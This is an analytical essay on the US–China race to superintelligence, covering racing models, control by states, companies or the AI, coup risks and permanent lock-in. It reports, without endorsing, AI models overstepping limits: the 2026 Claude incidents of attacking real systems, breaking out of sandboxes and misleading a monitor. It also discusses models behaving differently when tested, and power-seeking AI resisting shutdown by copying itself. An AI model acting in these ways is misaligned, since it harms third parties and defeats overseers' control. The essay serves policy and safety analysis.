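A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. The extra danger matters to its decision only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, so a team with many rivals has less reason to be careful. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

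Armstrong and colleagues give separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
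| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility both raise the risk. Knowledge of the teams' strengths raises it too, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. But when hostility is moderate, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can be more careful.

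As an exception, adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or enmity for real AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues also cap enmity at 1, so a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. This is hard to accept if the disaster is human extinction.

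### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be far worse than defeat. In their model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Four variables affect the decision:

- the capability gap between the states
- the winner's advantage, or how much better it is to win than to lose
- technological uncertainty, which makes the winner harder to predict
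- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compared with a safe win worth 1

If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that wins by racing loses control of its AI 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses and still wins never loses control.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers in a large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. These answers concern advanced AI in general and don't measure how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause, so 15 percent is best read as a plausible example.

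In a simplified version of the model, two equally capable states compete, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. The table gives one state's average result.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

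A lone racer comes first 90 percent of the time. When it does, it has an 85 percent chance of keeping control and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Overall, it wins and keeps control 76.5 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe 13.5 percent of the time.

When C is below about 2, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Preemption". When C is between about 2 and 22, a state does better by matching its rival, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable ("Trust"). When C is above about 22, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does ("Safe Harmony").

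The trust a state needs varies greatly within the middle range. At a C of 3, it should pause only if it sees more than a 67 percent chance that its rival will pause too. The threshold falls to 38 percent at a C of 5 and 14 percent at 10. A government that fears catastrophe only slightly more than losing would therefore need excellent inspections, while one that fears it far more could accept poor ones.

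The fourth world, "Subversion", arises only when the states are unequal. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. At the lower level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use, a laggard that races while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Once C is above about 1, the frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should keep racing until C reaches about 3.7. Opponents of an American slowdown fear that China would race in this way while the United States paused. A frontrunner that cared enough about catastrophe would still pause, because it would win two times out of three and make a disaster less likely.

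### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds of 2 and 22 depend heavily on the invented odds and payoffs. Each row below changes one assumption in the case of two equal states.

| Change | Racing is dominant below a C of | Pausing is dominant above a C of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 22 |
| The loser of a safe race gets 0.5 instead of 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| A lone racer wins 70% of the time, not 90% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
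| A racing winner loses control 5% of the time, not 15% | 7.9 | 75 |
| A pausing winner still loses control 5% of the time | 3.2 | 33 |

A smaller prize for winning makes restraint much easier. If the loser got half as much as the winner, both states could safely agree to pause even if they thought a catastrophe was only about half as bad as winning was good. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power therefore strengthen the case for restraint, because they suggest that second place would be bearable. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would have the same effect.

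Restraint is also easier if racing brings only a modest advantage. Roussel and colleagues find this when they increase a parameter they call technological uncertainty, which measures how much luck decides the winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula one state always wins.

They also assume that one state still wins after both have paused. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, instead assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence. An agreement then becomes workable when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

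The harm of losing doesn't appear in this formula because no country can lose if none of them race. That harm matters more if the rival could use the pause to prepare for when it ends. Negotiators would therefore need to settle what happens after a pause as well as during it.

### When the rival is already racing

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building an uncontrollable superintelligence and unleashing it may be the same act. If a rival secretly builds a superintelligence it can control, the country that held back cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. By the post's formula, that is true only if the harm from catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning.

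In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a gloomier result with more formal mathematics. If a catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, the harm appears on both sides when a player compares deploying AGI now with waiting, so it cancels out however large it is. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy AGI despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

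The case of two equal states shows why this can happen. A state whose rival is racing faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it races too, and 13.5 percent if it pauses. But pausing also cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent. If the lone racer always won, pausing would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Tan says the two models differ in timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan studies countries that expect their rival to keep racing whatever they do. If a rival would slow down in response, waiting would reduce the danger, so the danger would no longer cancel out of the choice between racing and waiting. Tan has therefore shown how hard it is for one country to leave a race by itself, but both countries could still want to leave it together.

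Tan proposes either making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize. Liability might restrain a company, but no court could make a superpower pay damages or enforce them after human extinction. Sharing the prize is more promising between states, provided the loser believes the winner will still share once it has superintelligence.

### Choosing more than once

Abraham and colleagues also model governments that can change their minds over repeated rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when AGI seems distant and careful development gives both countries higher returns in the meantime than a race would. As AGI gets closer, a country that cheats has less future cooperation to lose, so an agreement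 becomes harder to keep when it matters most. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, suggests that shared risks that accumulate over a series of games could still create conditions for cooperation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances steadily at a fraction, g, of the top speed of AI development. Disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid the danger by keeping pace with it, without stopping completely.

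In their model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of top speed. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between that limit and (1 − g)α, either racing or keeping a safe pace can be stable. Above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable, because even a firm with a reckless rival would gain by slowing down for a while. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to three quarters would lower them to 0.25 and 0.5, so faster safety research makes restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

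Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose firms hide new models for six months and safety research moves at half speed. A firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months' top-speed work before its rival notices, and can keep that lead even if the rival then races too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies, which Amodei has also proposed, could shorten how long a rival takes to notice.

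Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how close rivals are could increase danger, but the teams in their model choose only once. A team that discovers a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can respond to what they see their rivals do, so a firm that cheats has to expect retaliation.

More openness doesn't always help, and a slightly faster inspection system is not necessarily better than a slow one. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop but never restart, and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

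### Countries made of companies

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, which is a poor description of the United States, where several companies compete. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents face elections every four years, so a choice that helps a ruling party may harm the country later.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope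 to win.

Giving each firm more resources, such as chips, makes AGI safer when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous if it is above. So even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other, they would also have to bind their companies.

The models also usually assume that both sides agree about the payoffs. If they disagree, one sceptical government is enough to cause a race that the other doesn't want. Suppose, in the case of two equal states, that American leaders put C at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 10. The Americans would race whatever China did, and the Chinese would race in response, although they would have joined a mutual pause.

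A leader's personal payoffs may also differ from the country's. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death. That belief could lead an elderly president to accept a risk that younger citizens would refuse.

### Whether leaders fear catastrophe enough

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as a grave harm. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then joined hundreds of researchers in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In one poll that year, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. In another, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause extinction.

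Governments also responded. President Biden required developers to share safety test results in October 2023, and the next month 28 countries met in Britain and signed a declaration on AI risks. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This is good evidence that concern spread in 2023 but weak evidence that it has kept rising. To show a trend, polls would have to repeat the same question over time, but these asked different questions and mostly date from one year. They also measure worry, while C compares the harm of catastrophe with the value of winning. A voter can fear extinction and still think Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and supplied some of the polling.

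More recent evidence also shows widespread concern. The LessWrong post cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. It adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. Hassabis and Amodei expressed the preferences of players in a trust game, but they don't govern the United States.

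Trump's and Xi's views matter most, but there is little direct evidence of how either would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Xi has mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, while Trump has mostly talked about winning. Their failure to agree on a slowdown could mean that they dismiss the danger, or that they fear it but don't trust each other. In the first case, stronger evidence of danger might change their minds. In the second, they would need a way to check that the other side had stopped.

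## Who would be in control: a state, a company or the AI

Most arguments for and against racing to build superintelligence assume that the country whose developers built it first would control it. In practice, a company's employees train the model, officials try to influence the company, and the system may do what neither the company nor the officials want. Even if the United States built superintelligence before China, control could end up with the AI, with the company that made it, or with a few people who no longer needed anyone else's consent.

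### Why an AI might not have the aims its makers intend

Developers shape an AI's aims through training rather than writing them in directly. They have a model attempt enormous numbers of tasks, score the results, and adjust its weights so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. But the score may measure the wrong thing. If a hospital rewarded an AI for reducing complaints, the AI might learn to discard complaints instead of helping to fix their causes.

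If a model can finish every training task without breaking a rule, it will score equally well whether it has learned to obey the rules or only to finish the tasks. Its developers won't find out which it has learned until it meets a task that it can't finish honestly.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called training "more an art than a science", closer to growing something than building it. He warned that a fault might arise in training and stay hidden in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

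An AI with the wrong aims could be dangerous without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam, despite having nothing against ants. They add that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so a capable AI might seek them. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading its operators to leave it on.

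Amodei doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. The theory assumes that an AI will pursue only one narrow goal, but the models his company studies have picked up a mix of humanlike motives from their training text. He still expects some of their strange behaviour to be persistent and destructive, which he thinks is dangerous enough in a very capable system. In a 2023 review of the evidence, cited by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

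Haste makes all this worse because making a working system safe takes extra time. Finding out why a model behaves well is slow work, and a developer that expects a rival to release something next month has little time for it. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from spotting mistakes.

The race is more dangerous with many developers, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes.

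### What went wrong in 2026

Like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems that were off limits. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

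Anthropic at first said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise, but it withdrew that explanation after a closer look. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite plenty of evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on, stopping only when the proof was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack.

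Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no sign that the models hid their actions, worked with other agents or had any goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that AI will try to seize power, but stronger evidence that a developer can misjudge its own model. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When it tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

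According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, and Anthropic said it would assess the incident separately from its own four.

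Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the tests left out. But a government competing with a rival might well want cyberattacks and would have a reason to remove the safeguards. The tests that produced these failures therefore resemble military use more than office work.

Newer models have done better. When Anthropic recreated one such situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A different test measured how often a model used files or passwords from outside the area it was supposed to stay in. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did this in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2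 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

These improvements are only partly reassuring, because frontier models can often detect tests and, as Rendall and colleagues note, sometimes change their behaviour in response. A model that behaves well in a test it has detected may behave worse in real use.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In the real world, the same models might be more careful, or they might still say they were in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Developers can't yet tell which from tests alone, and neither could a government that relied on such a system in a crisis.

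### Companies and the government

Private companies build the frontier models, so they usually learn what a new model can do before any government does. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

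VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company had agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings, but they didn't announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

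If the reports are right, the US government was asking for something it could have ordered in its own laboratory. It also depended on the companies to tell it about a discovery that could threaten its secrets. They did so promptly, and both they and the government wanted the public to move to safer encryption. The next discovery might be one that a company would rather keep to itself, such as a much faster way to train AI.

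The government still has considerable power over what companies release. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". But a veto over release doesn't control how a company uses a model internally. Claude already wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), and an intelligence explosion could begin with models no customer has used.

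Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants governments to stop treating release as the main safety checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she says that any test before release could easily be rushed because companies are eager to launch. She wants regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. At the pace METR measured, the length of task AI can do nearly doubles in three months, so even quarterly checks could miss a lot.

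Control within a company can be uncertain too. In November 2023 Toner and three other OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal authority, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. A board that tried to stop a superintelligence project might likewise need the cooperation of the staff working on it.

Amodei's January essay mentions a "rogue corporate actor" alongside a dictator as someone who might use powerful AI to dominate the world. A company would start out weak, because it has no army and its data centres are on some government's territory. Officials could cut off the electricity or arrest the executives. But they would have to understand what was happening and act before the AI could protect its owners, and outsiders might find it hard to tell what a company with a few months of secret progress was doing.

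### How a few people could take power

Giving the government control would raise the question of who in the government had it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Anyone who attempts a coup today still depends on soldiers, officials and engineers who can refuse to help. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems replaced these people, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

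Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that was openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure until hardly anyone was left who could refuse an order.

The leaders of an AI project could instead make its systems secretly loyal to them. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service, and turn on the government when those leaders chose. The 2026 incidents make this more worrying, because Anthropic's tests missed faults that nobody had tried to hide.

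The remaining route, which doesn't require robots, is for a few officials or executives to have sole use of AI that surpasses everyone else at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to outmanoeuvre their opponents until nobody could stop them. This could begin legally, for example if a president's advisers had a system that Congress and the courts weren't allowed to use.

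The three propose defending against this with rules against using AI for such purposes, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Governments would buy AI for critical jobs from more than one supplier, so that no single developer could corrupt all of it. A race makes each of these defences harder. Audits take time, and sharing a system with Congress and the courts makes it harder to keep secret from China.

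Solving the alignment problem wouldn't remove the danger of a coup and could increase it, because someone planning a coup would want an AI that reliably obeys its operator. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious officer would, but the protection would then depend on the AI's judgement about what is legal. A coup might also hand power to the AI itself. Plotters who couldn't trust people to carry out their plan would have to trust the AI, and would have removed the people who might have noticed it misbehaving.

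### Handing over decisions willingly

People might also choose to give AI control because it made better decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters often argue that once evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They think the same reasoning will apply to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

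Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one likes the idea.

Mills attributed similar ideas to Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

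Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Castro thinks the executives may disagree less in practice than their language suggests.

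In Amodei's view, the report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear in these examples but harder to maintain in government. Drafting a budget, ranking welfare claims and selecting military targets are all tasks, and a government that gave them all to AI would have handed over much of the work of governing without ever deciding to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a future in which nobody understands finance or politics well enough to know what is happening. Elections would continue, but voters and ministers would have little understanding of their choices.

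Competition between states also adds pressure to hand control to machines. In another February interview, Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. China could reason the same way about American weapons. Each side might prefer to keep people in charge but still hand over control because human officers take longer to decide than machines. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is meant to prevent this in major military operations, but its value depends on whether the two governments would keep to it even while losing a battle.

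### Whether a democratic lead still gives better odds

Someone can accept all these dangers and still want democracies to win. An American president who wanted to use AI to rule without limits would have to overcome courts, Congress, state governments, the press and several competing AI companies. China's Communist Party already controls the army and the courts, so its leader wouldn't need a coup. Control by an American company might also be less bad than control by the party if a later government could still take that control back. These differences matter more if the result would be hard to reverse.

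This reply is persuasive about control by people. It does little to address loss of control, since an AI with the wrong aims would be equally dangerous wherever it was built. It also assumes that the checks would survive the effort to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right aims.

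Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that going faster raises a democracy's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent but lowers the chance that people keep control of the AI from 80 to 60 percent. Suppose also that, if people keep control, the public can still remove those in charge 85 percent of the time when a democracy has won and 10 percent of the time when a dictatorship has. The last column assumes that racing in secret weakens a democracy's own checks.

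| | Slower pace | Race | Race in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democracy comes first | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| People keep control of the AI | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Winning democracy stays accountable | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| Winning dictatorship becomes accountable | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the public ends up in charge | 38% | 37.5% | 33% |

With these figures, racing gains nothing even though a democracy is much more likely to win. If haste lowered the chance of keeping control only to 70 percent, an open race would do better, at about 44 percent. The case for a democratic lead is therefore strongest when gaining the lead sacrifices little safety and the winning government remains open to challenge. A country that gave up both to get ahead would have less reason to expect its citizens to be in charge afterwards.

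## Whether the outcome could become permanent

A bad government does less harm if people can eventually get rid of it. No empire or dictatorship has lasted for ever, but in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make permanent rule possible. MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Lock-in can be defined as a sudden, large narrowing of the ways the future could turn out. By this definition, a locked-in society can still change. If the United States or China became supreme, its government might change many times over the following centuries, but some futures would already be very unlikely. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot.

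### How AI could preserve a political order

Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution permanently. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make the robots and AI systems that serve as soldiers and police obey the same rules. It could store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so no single attack could destroy them all. The AGI would change as it learned, so the government would sometimes load the original version and have it check that the current one still had the same aims. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

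Copying protects well against accidents. If each of ten copies had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in a hundred billion billion. But copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original, because every copy would contain it.

### What has ended regimes before

Many policies have ended with the ruler who imposed them. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years of her death Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would not lose its leader to old age, but it might still split because each copy would share Stalin's ambition to rule.

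Regimes have also fallen because their own people turned on them. Obedient AI soldiers and police could remove much of this danger, as they could for coup plotters. MacAskill adds that rulers may eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and perhaps of children too. A dictatorship could then do without mass surveillance, because its subjects would never want to rebel. Choosing children's preferences would require a much larger advance on present technology than building obedient robots.

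Other regimes ended because they lost wars. AI would remove this cause only if one power became so strong that no outsider could defeat it, and nuclear weapons make that doubtful.

A society's beliefs can change without a rebellion. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If people could live indefinitely, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs, this source of change would weaken. Such editing could spread without a dictator, because communities might press their members to make themselves unable to hold views the community found repugnant. But it depends on discoveries in neuroscience that nobody has made.

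A government wouldn't need all these technologies at once. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use the time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for another 40. To use invented numbers, if the risk of losing power were 10 percent in the first period and halved in each later one, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stayed at 10 percent in every period, the regime would eventually fall, but it would have a 35 percent chance of surviving for more than 10,000 years, which would hardly differ from permanence for the people living under it.

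### Why it might not last

The economist Robin Hanson disputes much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson points out that things can last without keeping the same values. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their aims often change greatly. Although software doesn't age, it "rots" as the systems around it change, until it no longer works properly.

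The checks in *AGI and Lock-in* are meant to prevent this kind of drift by letting an institution consult an exact copy of its founder, which no company or city has ever been able to do. However, a copy from 2040 might not understand a dispute in 2400. Officials might change its views by teaching it enough to understand the dispute, but without that teaching it might give a useless answer. A copy can therefore preserve a rule more easily than the rule's purpose.

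The scheme also requires its makers to give an AGI exactly the aims they want, which developers can't yet do reliably. A government that made a small error could lock in something it never intended. An AGI with the wrong aims might pass its own inspections, because the original it was compared with would have the same fault.

Hanson's other main objection is that immortal powers could go on competing with one another. He thinks one of them could impose its values everywhere only after a sudden jump in AI ability, which he doubts will happen. In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar also list a future in which competitors soon catch up with the first country to build AGI and existing governments carry on.

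Institutions might also decay in unprecedented ways. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set in about 2049, describes AI systems that choose which news people see to hold their attention. Governments respond to whatever causes the most outrage and gradually lose the ability to plan for the long term. This could bring down a regime that was meant to last for centuries. But in this scenario outdated values also become fixed in government, so a society might be left with institutions that work badly and that no one can repair.

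A gradual handover of decisions to AI could be just as hard to reverse, even though no ruler would have planned it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the possible result "value erosion", because things people care about could disappear along the way.

Attempts to prevent lock-in might also cause it. MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity would avoid irreversible decisions while it worked out what a good society would be. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in worse ones. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to restrain every competitor might keep its own values in place.

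### Permanence without conquest

Two countries could lock in an arrangement by treaty. Suppose the United States and China each trained its military AI to obey a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure of that. The treaty could then hold even if both governments came to regret it. MacAskill thinks both might want such a treaty, though not necessarily a permanent one, because it would let them avoid a war.

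A balance of power could also last if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage might be permanent in space, where an attacker would have to cross enormous distances. The first countries to settle other star systems might then keep them indefinitely. The competition could start within the solar system. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built industry in space before its rivals could become far richer than them without attacking anyone.

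In these cases, neither country would have to defeat the other, so Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power don't rule them out. Each government might even lock in its own system at home, leaving a democratic bloc and an authoritarian one side by side for centuries. People in the authoritarian bloc could at least point to democracy abroad as an example.

Some advocates of democracy also hope for a lasting result. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* imagined an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises the phrase for implying that the right technology would make a fragile achievement permanent. The hope for permanence is also in tension with Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracy, that it can recognise its mistakes. A permanent democratic advantage would preserve that ability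 only if voters could still change how their countries used the advantage.

### Whose values AI would carry

Long before anyone could lock in a constitution, American and Chinese AI systems will be helping people learn, work and deal with their governments. A student in Nairobi who asks a Chinese model about the Tiananmen Square protests might get a different answer from an American model's, or no answer. Some analysts therefore see a contest over the character of AI as well as its power.

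Bill Drexel thinks AI could change the human condition as nuclear weapons and space travel did. His report on this contest, CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), rates how much influence the two powers have in four areas and how likely they are to cooperate.

| Area | A question it raises | Influence of the two powers | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct of war | Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills? | Medium | Low |
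| State power | How closely may a government watch its citizens? | High | Negligible |
| Bioethics | May people design their children's genes? | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | How far should AI run dangerous systems? | Medium | Medium to low |

Drexel expected so little cooperation that he wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. He feared that if the two countries were nearly equal, each would lower its ethical standards to keep up with the other. This reverses the usual argument that a race itself lowers standards. It has the same weakness as other arguments for a lead, because American companies would still be racing one another.

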